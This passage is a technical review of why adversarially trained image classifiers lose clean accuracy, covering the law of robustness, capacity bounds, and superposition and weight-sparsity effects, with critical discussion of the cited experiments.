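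No linear classifier resists this attack well. For those that take a simple vote among some of the features, Nakkiran proves that

$$\text{error under attack} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the budget. Counting more features lowers the clean error, and the error under attack must then approach 100%. Yet rounding every feature to +1 or −1 before adding them up undoes the attack completely, and the resulting classifier is both accurate and robust. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the weak features are continuous, no such repair is possible and the trade-off binds every classifier. Here it binds only the simple ones.

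Mądry and colleagues found something like this rounding in their robust MNIST network, whose first layer had learned to threshold the pixels. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so a threshold removes most perturbations while changing the image little. There is no comparably simple method for colour photographs.

Nakkiran's second task needs a far more complex classifier. As in Prach and Lampert's task, an attacker can erase the one tiny number that reveals the label. But while Prach and Lampert's learner sees too few examples to discover the underlying rule, Nakkiran's rule takes exponential time to compute, so a small network could not apply it even with complete knowledge of the data. Nakkiran concedes that such a rule is unlikely to appear in nature and suggests imagining one that is only too hard for networks of a given size.

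*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) applies similar reasoning to ordinary training. If perturbed data are harder to fit than clean data, a network that minimises its training error will learn the simple features first and leave the complex robust ones unused.

### The law of robustness

These examples show that robustness can require a larger network, but not how much larger. The best-known general estimate uses the Lipschitz constant, which measures how steeply a function can change. For a function $f$ it is the smallest number $L$ such that

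$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

Suppose a network with Lipschitz constant $L$ decides between two classes by the sign of its output. If the output on a picture is +1, no change to the picture of Euclidean length below $1/L$ can flip the decision. A small Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees robustness, provided the network is also confident and correct.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a network which fits noisy data closely can have a small Lipschitz constant only if it has very many parameters. Let there be $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each, and let the network have $p$ parameters. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the squared error that even a perfect predictor would make, because the input doesn't fully determine the label. With high probability over the choice of training data,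 every network in the class satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \le \sigma^2-\tau \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the amount by which the training error falls below the noise level, and $\tilde\Omega$ hides constants and logarithms. Fitting $n$ examples somehow takes about $n$ parameters. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 takes about $nd$.

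The idea of the proof is short:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant $L$ and give the training inputs random labels of +1 and −1.
2. In high dimensions, a function that changes slowly has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. It can't often be close to both +1 and −1, and the less common of the two values occurs with probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
3. The chance that this function fits all $n$ labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
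4. A network with $p$ parameters of limited size can compute roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is at most about $e^{\,p-nd/L^2}$.
5. This is negligible unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to $L \ge \sqrt{nd/p}$.

The estimate is close to the best possible. If the inputs are about a distance of 1 apart, one can place a smooth bump on each training input and set its height by the label. The sum of the bumps fits all the training data with a Lipschitz constant of order 1. It takes $n(d+1)$ parameters, because each of the $n$ bumps needs $d$ numbers for its position and one for its height.

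The theorem rests on three assumptions. The labels must contain some noise, since otherwise the class might include a smooth function that is simply correct. The parameters must not be astronomically large, and the output must depend on them smoothly. And the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which is the property used in the second step. Formally, for some constant $c$ and every bounded function with Lipschitz constant $L$,

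$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big) \le 2\,e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions, in which each component could represent a different kind of image.

Later work has tried to loosen these conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) studies inputs without the concentration property. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) studies inputs whose density has a concave logarithm. Bubeck and Sellke covered only a stricter subclass of these. They also showed that the limit on parameter size is necessary for three-layer networks, but left open whether it is necessary for two-layer networks. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies that case.

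### Applying the law to image classifiers

For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The parameter counts below follow from the layer sizes of each design:

| Network | Parameters | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ResNet of Mądry and colleagues | 0.46 million | 18 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 2.1 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 1.8 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 0.76 |
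| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 0.65 |

Only the ratios between rows mean much, because the constants and logarithms hidden in the theorem are large. The designs common in early work have a third or a quarter of 154 million parameters, and the largest recent ones have more than 154 million. The calculation can't support the conclusion that networks have only just become big enough.

One reason is that the number of pixel values probably overstates $d$. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than arbitrary arrays of pixels, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller "effective" dimension. They cite estimates of slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If 40 were also right for CIFAR-10, $nd$ would be 2 million, and every WideResNet in the table would have more parameters than the law requires.

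Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion they call highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumps from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reaches about 95% at 3 million. An effective dimension between 15 and 150 would put $nd$ between 1 and 10 million. That is roughly the right region, and closer than the 60,000 given by the classical rule of one parameter per example, but rough agreement is easy to get when the assumed dimension spans a tenfold range.

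For ImageNet, they suppose an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the pixel count and estimate that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion, and they suggest that good robust ImageNet models may not exist yet simply because networks are too small. But they also cite an estimate of 40 for the effective dimension, and with that value the same formula gives about 560 million parameters, no more than in networks people had already trained. Both parameter counts are uncertain because, as they warn, data confined to a small region can behave as if its dimension were higher. Bunzel lists a version of Swin-L, an image transformer with about 200 million parameters, at 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy on ImageNet. The robust accuracy may be somewhat too high because the network uses MeanSparse, but the network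 still performs reasonably well with a fiftieth of the 10 billion parameters.

A bigger problem with this explanation of the accuracy gap is that the law applies to networks that fit noisy training labels, whereas the gap is measured on new pictures. A network could classify new pictures accurately and robustly without fitting the noise in its training set, and the law would not limit such a network. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early, before the network fits the noise, could avoid the need for a large network.

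The leading network on RobustBench was trained with 300 million synthetic images, so $nd$ is around 920 billion, about 2,500 times its number of parameters. The law can't be a simple requirement for robustness, because adding so many images would then have made the task hopeless. The network presumably does so well in part because it has far too many images to memorise their noise.

The theorem and the experiments also measure robustness differently. The theorem uses the $\ell_2$ norm, while most experiments use $\ell_\infty$. The theorem's Lipschitz constant covers all possible inputs, including ones that look like static, whereas robust accuracy depends only on inputs near real images. Bubeck and Sellke expect a version of the theorem to hold for $\ell_\infty$, and describe the relation between training error, the Lipschitz constant and robust test error as an open problem.

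### Fitting the training set and generalising from it

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, treat training and test error separately and find that they require very different numbers of parameters. About $Nd$ parameters (ignoring logarithmic factors) are enough to classify $N$ separated training examples correctly under every allowed perturbation, as long as the perturbation budget is less than a quarter of the smallest distance between the classes. In the worst case, at least about $\sqrt{Nd}$ are necessary. For CIFAR-10, these bounds are 154 million and 12,400 parameters.

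Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, narrow this range by following how the requirement grows with the budget. They use the ratio $\rho$ of the budget to half the smallest distance between differently labelled examples. When $\rho$ is below $1/(5N\sqrt{d})$, robustness costs nothing extra, and about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters suffice, as they do for ordinary memorisation. Above $1/(5\sqrt{d})$, the sufficient number grows as

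$$N d^2 \rho^4$$

so doubling the budget multiplies it by 16.

The range where robustness needs no extra parameters is tiny for images, ending at a ratio of about 0.00000007 on CIFAR-10. Two CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can't be more than 55.4 apart in the $\ell_2$ norm, so the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 gives a ratio of at least 0.018, well inside the range where the fourth power applies. However, the fourth-power bound gives a number of parameters that is enough for even the worst-case dataset, and it doesn't show that real photographs need that many.

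Li and colleagues find an exponential requirement for test error. Their construction extends the row of points from the two-dimensional example to $d$ dimensions. They make a grid with $K$ positions along each of the first $d-1$ axes and label each grid point by an arbitrary rule. The last coordinate is slightly above one half for one label and slightly below it for the other. A flat boundary at one half classifies every clean input correctly, and an efficient algorithm can learn it from a moderate number of examples.

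An attacker can move the last coordinate across one half, so a robust classifier has to reproduce the arbitrary rule on most of the $K^{d-1}$ grid points. Networks with few parameters can't represent enough different functions to do this for every possible rule. Li and colleagues make this precise with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. If one size of network could reach 90% robust accuracy whatever the rule, a somewhat larger network able to represent all these classifiers would have a VC dimension of at least $0.05\,K^{d-1}$. The VC dimension of ordinary networks grows only polynomially with their size, so the size must be exponential in $d$. With ten positions per axis and $d = 3{,}072$, the grid has $10^{3071}$ points.

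Li and colleagues conjecture from this that the low robust test accuracy of real networks comes from their limited expressive power, not from the training algorithms. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it concerns the hardest possible rule for labeling the data. They prove a similar exponential bound for clean accuracy when the data are only known to be separated, yet networks of ordinary size classify photographs well, so the labels of photographs evidently follow a much more regular rule than the worst case. The main theorem also assumes that a flat boundary separates the classes in the clean data, which makes the clean task easy but leaves the rule behind the robust labels arbitrary.

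A network also needs fewer parameters if the data have few degrees of freedom. Li and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a size exponential in roughly $k$ is enough for inputs on a smooth $k$-dimensional surface, and that in the worst case it can't be much smaller. They cite work that compresses MNIST digits to about ten numbers. A network whose size is exponential in 10 may be feasible, unlike one whose size is exponential in 3,072.

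### Whether large networks still lack capacity

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) claims that even real networks with far more parameters than training examples lack the capacity for adversarial training. In its experiments, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 struggled to reach zero error on attacked CIFAR-10 training photographs in 100 passes through the data, although such networks easily memorise clean ones. Adding many more parameters reduced this error only by a small factor. At an attack budget of 16/255, ResNet-18 struggled to reach zero error even on the clean training photographs.

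The paper's explanation is that adversarial training smooths the network's output around every training picture, and that the volume to smooth grows as $(1+\varepsilon)^d$, a factor of about $10^{41}$ for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. But volume is a poor measure of the capacity needed, because a constant function is perfectly smooth over any volume and needs only one parameter. The network needs capacity to bend its boundary where differently labelled neighbourhoods come close together, as in the row of squares, and nobody knows how many bends photographs require.

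There is also good evidence that large networks can fit attacked training data. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached a loss of 0.0218 on such data, and one of Yang and colleagues' networks classified about 93% of attacked training photographs correctly. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) replaced the labels with completely random ones, leaving no pattern to learn, and found that deep networks could still memorise the adversarial examples. Some adversarial training algorithms failed to converge in this setting, which Dong and colleagues traced partly to unstable gradients. Errors that remain after 100 passes may therefore result from the training process, and the 2020 paper acknowledges that long enough training might remove them.

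Its proposed remedy further tests the capacity claim. If capacity is scarce, more of it should go to the images that matter most, so the method gives more weight to training images on which PGD can fool the network in few steps. On a WideResNet-32-10, this raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 51.96% to 57.81% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.92% to 85.75%. But under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which works on the differences between the network's output scores, the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks fell to around 40% both with and without the weighting. Most of the benefit therefore seems specific to PGD, and the result lends little support to the idea that scarce capacity limited robustness.

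In the same experiments, the unweighted WideResNet became less robust on test pictures as adversarial training continued. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 51.96% at its best point in training to 46.73% at the end. A small convolutional network overfitted less in this way than ResNet-18, but its accuracy was lower overall. A network that overfits attacked pictures has enough capacity to memorise details that don't carry over to new ones, so its problem is unlikely to be simply a lack of capacity.

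More parameters often help, especially when training uses strong attacks and a great deal of data, and measured scaling laws quantify the benefit. But *GRAPE* (2026) cites a systematic comparison of network designs in which removing capacity from the last group of layers sometimes improved robustness. *GRAPE* also tests whether the same amount of computation can produce a more compact and more robust network if adversarial training starts with a small network and releases more hidden units as it proceeds.

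## Whether robust networks represent fewer features

A network can also have too few dimensions for its features. Each layer turns a picture into a list of numbers, one per neuron, and the length of that list is the layer's number of dimensions. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Because of the overlap, a change in one feature disturbs the values the network computes for others, and an attacker can add up many such disturbances. If adversarial training removes the overlap, the network may represent fewer features and lose the accuracy they provided.

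### Superposition and interference

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this question in networks small enough to analyse completely. They use "feature" to mean roughly a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, such as a curve at a certain angle. Ilyas and colleagues define the term more broadly, as any function of the input.

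The input $x$ to the toy network is a list of $n$ made-up feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m < n$ numbers and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The $i$-th column of $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the narrow layer. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on the more important features. Multiplying out the formula gives the output for feature $j$:

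$$x'_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|W_j\|^2 x_j + \sum_{i \ne j} (W_j \cdot W_i)\, x_i + b_j\Big)$$

The sum is the interference from other features. It vanishes if all the directions are at right angles, but a layer with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ such directions. Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping the $m$ most important features and ignoring the rest. With the ReLU, representing more than $m$ features can work better if the features are sparse. Overlapping features are then seldom active together, the ReLU removes negative interference, and a slightly negative $b_j$ removes small positive interference. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented two of them. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as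 a pentagon.

This works because harmful combinations of features are rare in ordinary data, but an attacker can create them deliberately. If the attacker adds $\delta$ to the input and output $j$ stays positive, the output changes by $\sum_i (W_j \cdot W_i)\,\delta_i$. When the unit-length directions of five features form a pentagon, each feature has an overlap of 1 with itself, 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two. Raising one feature by 0.1 raises its own output by 0.1. If the attacker also raises its neighbours by 0.1 and lowers the other two by 0.1, that output rises by 0.32 in total, and more than two thirds of the change comes from features that should have no effect on it.

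For an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the largest possible change is

$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (W_j \cdot W_i)^2}$$

With unit-length directions, the sum under the root averages at least $n/m$ over the features, however the network arranges them. The average squared error that an attacker can cause in an output therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of features per dimension. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 10% of the average input length, vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension and more than tripled as superposition formed. More training data would not necessarily help, because superposition is the best solution for sparse clean data even when the data is unlimited.

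"Toy Models of Superposition" points out that if superposition makes networks vulnerable, robust models should perform worse, because they would have to give up superposition and represent fewer features. The paper makes no firm claim about how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition. In a brief trial, adversarial training reduced superposition in the toy network, but eliminating it took attacks as large as 80% of the input's norm.

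### Changing superposition and robustness in toy networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the connection in both directions, using 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions. They counted features per dimension by summing the squared entries of $W$ and dividing by the number of dimensions. This works because a represented feature's direction has a length of about 1, and an ignored feature's has a length of about 0.

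Gorton and Lewis first varied the amount of superposition across 30 networks by changing the sparsity of the data. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where the features formed opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, which could distort the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because sparser inputs activate fewer outputs for an attacker to disturb.

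They then trained networks to be robust, using an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These networks represented fewer features per dimension than standard networks trained at the same sparsity. In one pair of networks they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one. But robust networks often withstood attacks better than expected from their number of features per dimension, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well.

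These networks only copy their input. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, moved the experiment to a simple classification task. Each input value is evidence for one of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. The network computes $h = W_e x$, with $m$ dimensions, and then a score for each class, $z = W_d h$. If $w_c$ is the row of $W_d$ for class $c$, an attack $\delta$ changes the lead of a target class $t$ over the source class $s$ by $(w_t - w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta$. For a given length of $\delta$, this is largest when

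$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

The evidence for a third class $c$ therefore changes in proportion to the overlap between its direction and $w_t - w_s$. If all the class directions were at right angles to each other, only the evidence for the source and target classes would change.

The attacks that PGD found pointed almost exactly in the predicted direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is unsurprising because the network is linear, so the formula is the gradient of the lead, and PGD follows gradients. In a 2026 replication, the two directions matched even in networks without superposition, where the attacks failed.

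Robust accuracy is more informative. In this task one can recompute the correct class after the attack, so an attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the true one. The table gives robust accuracy in the original experiment and in the replication:

| Classes per dimension ($k/m$) | $m=2$, original | $m=2$, replication | $m=5$, original | $m=5$, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
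| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

More classes also give a network more ways to be wrong, but this can't explain the whole decline, because five classes in five dimensions were harder to attack than four classes in two dimensions in both the original and the replication. The replicators trained for four times as many steps, which they think made their two-dimensional networks more robust. They also used random starting points and repeated attempts for each attack. The paper lists these settings, but the released code lacked them, and this difference probably explains some of the lower figures at $m=5$ and $k/m$ of 2 or more.

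### Looking for the effect in image classifiers

Nobody knows the true list of features in an image classifier, so researchers estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations (the numbers its neurons output) by combining a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They compared four ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, one standard and three adversarially trained with $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of directions in use, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

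Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But the activations of a robust network may vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap less.

They also found that PGD raised the average number of active dictionary directions in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. This fits the idea that attacks work by activating many interfering features. However, an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may also need more directions to describe unfamiliar activations. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't say how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition, because they have no way to change its superposition directly.

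Stevinson and colleagues came closer to such an intervention by inserting a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. On CIFAR-10, they varied this layer from two to ten dimensions. With two dimensions, the ten class directions have to overlap heavily, and an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". The overlaps predicted these side effects well, with a correlation of 0.89, but the correlation fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions.

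Widening the layer hardly made the network more robust, though. The average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, and clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under a PGD attack of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity. But widening also removed most of the overlap in this layer, and nearly all of the vulnerability remained. Superposition in earlier layers could be responsible, or something else could be. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary.

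### Which features adversarial training removes

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examines which features disappear in the same toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Elimadi counted a feature as dropped if its direction had a length below 0.01. When all 100 features had the same distribution, adversarial training dropped more of them than ordinary training at each of four sparsity levels between 78% and 90%. Elimadi chose this range because the difference appears consistently there. At 98% sparsity and above, both kinds of training kept every feature.

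In the second experiment, Elimadi imitated the robust and non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues by multiplying 30 of the features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, whereas ordinary training dropped none at 88% and 90% sparsity.

The design largely guarantees this result. The attack radius is 10% of the mean input length, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. The mean length, calculated from the published data code, is about 13.5 at 78% sparsity and 9.4 at 90%, so the radius is about 1.35 and 0.94 respectively. That is roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature can take. It also exceeds the typical combined length of all the weak features active in an input, which is about 0.7 and 0.5 respectively, so an attacker could erase all the weak features in a typical input without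 using the full radius.

The network also loses almost nothing by dropping the 70 weak features, because together they make up only 0.26% of the average squared length of the input. Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features in photographs can be far more useful. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training can completely remove fragile, nearly useless features, but not what happens to fragile features that are useful.

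The experiment with identical features is better evidence that overlap matters, because adversarial training reduced the number of features the network represented even though none was more fragile than the others.

### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition were the main reason for vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition in every network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) and found that adversarial training increased the number of features in some networks and decreased it in others.

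Their count also starts from a sparse autoencoder. They add up how strongly each dictionary feature responds over many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives feature $i$ a share $p_i$. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one feature has 97% of the total and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing by the number of neurons $N$ gives $\psi = F/N$, and Bereska and colleagues call it superposition when $\psi$ is above 1. They didn't use the count based on squared weights because it requires knowing the true features and would change if the weights of a real network were rescaled. In toy networks, where the right answer is known, their measure had a correlation of 0.94 with that answer.

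They then trained networks of different sizes against PGD on tasks of varying difficulty. One dataset was Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows clothing and is harder to classify.

| Network | Task | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8 units or 8 filters | MNIST, any number of classes tested | fewer |
| One hidden layer, 512 units or 64 filters | MNIST, even with all ten classes | more |
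| Small networks with several layers | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two classes | up to twice as many |
| Small networks with several layers | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | up to 60% fewer, mainly in early layers |
| ResNet-18, full width | CIFAR-10 | up to 50% fewer in early layers, up to four times as many in late ones |
| ResNet-18, a quarter of the width | CIFAR-10 | somewhat fewer in early layers, no increase in late ones |

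Bereska and colleagues attribute the pattern to how demanding the task is relative to the size of the network. A network with spare capacity adds features that help it withstand attacks, while one with too little capacity reduces the number of features it represents. Some results don't fit this explanation. In some three-class tasks, training at a budget of 0.1 increased the number of features and training at 0.3 reduced it. Two-class networks also occasionally had fewer features than three-class ones.

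The ResNet-18 results seem to conflict with those of Gorton and Lewis, who found signs of less superposition in robust versions of the same architecture. The different tasks may explain this. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a ResNet-18 may have too little capacity for it but plenty for CIFAR-10. The two groups also used different measures, and either measure could be misleading.

An increase in $F$ doesn't necessarily mean more overlap. Bereska and colleagues report most changes relative to the same network without adversarial training, so a doubling could mean that a layer with 500 neurons went from 100 effective features to 200, which could still all have separate directions. $F$ also rises when a network uses the same features more evenly. Their statistical analysis pooled clean and attacked inputs, so part of an increase may come from the attacks activating extra features. They recommend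 using the measure for comparisons, not as a literal count.

### What this implies for wider and deeper networks

If small networks drop features under adversarial training because they lack capacity, wider ones should lose less accuracy, especially on hard tasks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network may need enough capacity for the extra defensive features to become robust without losing capability. The two ResNets that Mądry and colleagues trained fit this prediction, since the wider one had the smaller accuracy gap. But nobody counted the features in those networks, and width could have helped in other ways.

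A network needs many more weights to represent features separately. Giving each of 100 features its own direction takes 100 dimensions instead of 20, and making every layer five times wider multiplies the number of weights by about 25.

Extra width can recover only the features that a network dropped for lack of room. If the attacker can reverse a pattern in the photograph itself, the network can't rely on that pattern however many neurons it has. The accuracy gap should therefore shrink as networks get wider, but it may not close. Elimadi's experiment can't separate the two kinds of loss, because the layer always had 20 dimensions. Repeating it with 100 dimensions would show whether adversarial training still drops the weak features when nothing forces them to overlap.

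Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objected to the superposition explanation. He argued that if narrow layers have more superposition, and superposition makes networks vulnerable, then a deep, narrow network should be less robust than a shallow, wide one with the same performance and number of parameters. Casper cited 2022 experiments by Huang and colleagues that found the opposite.

Davies questioned the first premise in *All of Xander Davies's Comments + Replies*, arguing that if both networks learn the same features and have the same number of neurons, there is no obvious reason for the deep one to have more superposition. Casper answered that it depends on whether one means superposition in the whole network or in a single layer. If a layer has to carry a fixed amount of information about the picture, a narrow layer must pack more of it into each neuron.

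Making a network four times deeper while keeping the number of weights constant means halving its width, which leaves twice as many neurons overall but half as many in each layer. Davies is right if different layers can represent different features, whereas Casper is right if most features have to pass through every layer. In the latter case, the result of Huang and colleagues counts against superposition as the main cause of vulnerability. It wouldn't rule out a smaller role, because depth may make networks more robust for unrelated reasons that outweigh the effect of narrower layers.

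## What adversarial training does to weights and activations

Researchers can measure a network's weights and its neurons' responses to images directly, although they can only estimate how many features it represents. Robust and standard networks differ in both weights and responses, and several of the differences look as if they could lower accuracy. Few researchers have tested whether a difference causes the accuracy loss, which requires changing that property and measuring the effect on accuracy.

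### The penalty in a linear classifier

The clearest case is a linear classifier, which computes $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and chooses the label +1 or −1 by the sign of the result. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the input changes the output by $w \cdot \delta$. If each coordinate may move by at most $\varepsilon$, the attacker does most damage by moving every coordinate the full distance, in the direction set by the sign of its weight:

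$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} |w \cdot \delta| = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1$$

For a loss $\ell$ that depends on how far the output lies on the correct side of zero, adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

$$\ell\big(y\,(w \cdot x + b) - \varepsilon \|w\|_1\big)$$

and so penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Compare a classifier that has a single weight of 1 with one that has a hundred weights of 0.1. Both have a Euclidean norm of 1, but their absolute weights sum to 1 and 10. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can shift the output of the single-weight classifier by 0.031 and that of the other by 0.31. An $\ell_2$ budget would make the two equally vulnerable, because the largest shift would then be $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$.

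*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives a short version of this derivation and equates the effect with $\ell_1$ regularisation, which adds the sum of absolute weights to the loss and drives many weights to exactly zero. The match is imperfect because adversarial training puts the penalty inside the loss function rather than adding it to the loss. Once the classifier gets an example right by a wide margin, the penalty on that example hardly matters, whereas ordinary $\ell_1$ regularisation keeps pushing the weights down.

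In a linear classifier, this penalty can directly reduce accuracy. Averaging many weak features requires many small weights, which the penalty discourages. This is why adversarial training removed the weak features, and the accuracy they provided, in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues.

### Why deep networks need not follow

In a deep network, the gradient with respect to the input takes the place of $w$. For a small budget, the worst-case loss is roughly

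$$L(x, y) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x, y)\|_1$$

so the penalty falls on the gradient, which combines the weights of all the layers. The weights of an individual layer don't have to become small or sparse. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU neuron by ten, along with its bias, and dividing the weights out of it by ten changes neither the network's output nor its gradient, but it does change the sum of absolute weights in both layers.

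Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, work out what the gradient penalty does to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the number of training examples and neurons grows and the budget shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible loss on clean data. Among such classifiers, it has the smallest combination of average $\ell_1$ gradient norm and a measure of complexity.

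In this limit, a sparser gradient doesn't reduce clean accuracy. Lunk and colleagues also found sparser gradients in ResNet-18 networks trained with small budgets, with accuracy comparable to standard training. Their theorem uses an objective that matches adversarial training exactly only for certain loss functions, and it doesn't cover a fixed budget such as 8/255, where accuracy drops substantially.

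### Sparser weights in small networks, fewer idle filters in large ones

Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked at the weights themselves. They measured sparsity by dividing the sum of a layer's absolute weights by its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

$$\bar{s}(W) = \frac{\|W\|_1}{\|W\|_F}$$

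The ratio is 1 for the single weight in the linear example and 10 for the hundred small ones, so a lower value means sparser weights. A layer's singular values measure how strongly the layer passes on signals in different directions, and the same ratio applied to them gives the layer's effective rank. A layer with a low effective rank responds mainly to a few directions.

Langenberg and colleagues took two small standard networks and continued training them on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.05. In a fully connected MNIST network with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, the first layer became clearly sparser and lower in rank. In a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, the first two layers became sparser, but the rank of the second fell only slightly. They give the sizes of these changes only in plots.

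The MNIST network's weights changed most, yet its clean accuracy rose from 95.08% to 96.89% after training against PGD, perhaps partly because it had trained for longer. The Fashion-MNIST network's clean accuracy fell from 90.41% to 86.40%.

Langenberg and colleagues also tried to produce sparse and low-rank weights without adversarial training, by adding penalties to the ordinary loss. On Fashion-MNIST, they obtained these results:

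| Training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.41% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 86.40% |
| Ordinary, sparsity penalty on the first two layers | 89.17% |
| The same, plus a rank penalty of 0.05 on the second layer | 86.23% |
| The same, with a rank penalty of 0.1 | 86.14% |
| The same, with a rank penalty of 0.5 | 83.99% |

The penalties made the networks more robust, though less so than adversarial training did. Forcing the rank down can also lower clean accuracy. But adversarial training lowered accuracy about as much as the rank penalty did while reducing the second layer's effective rank only slightly, whereas the rank penalty reduced it considerably. Low rank therefore probably explains little of the four-point loss in this network.

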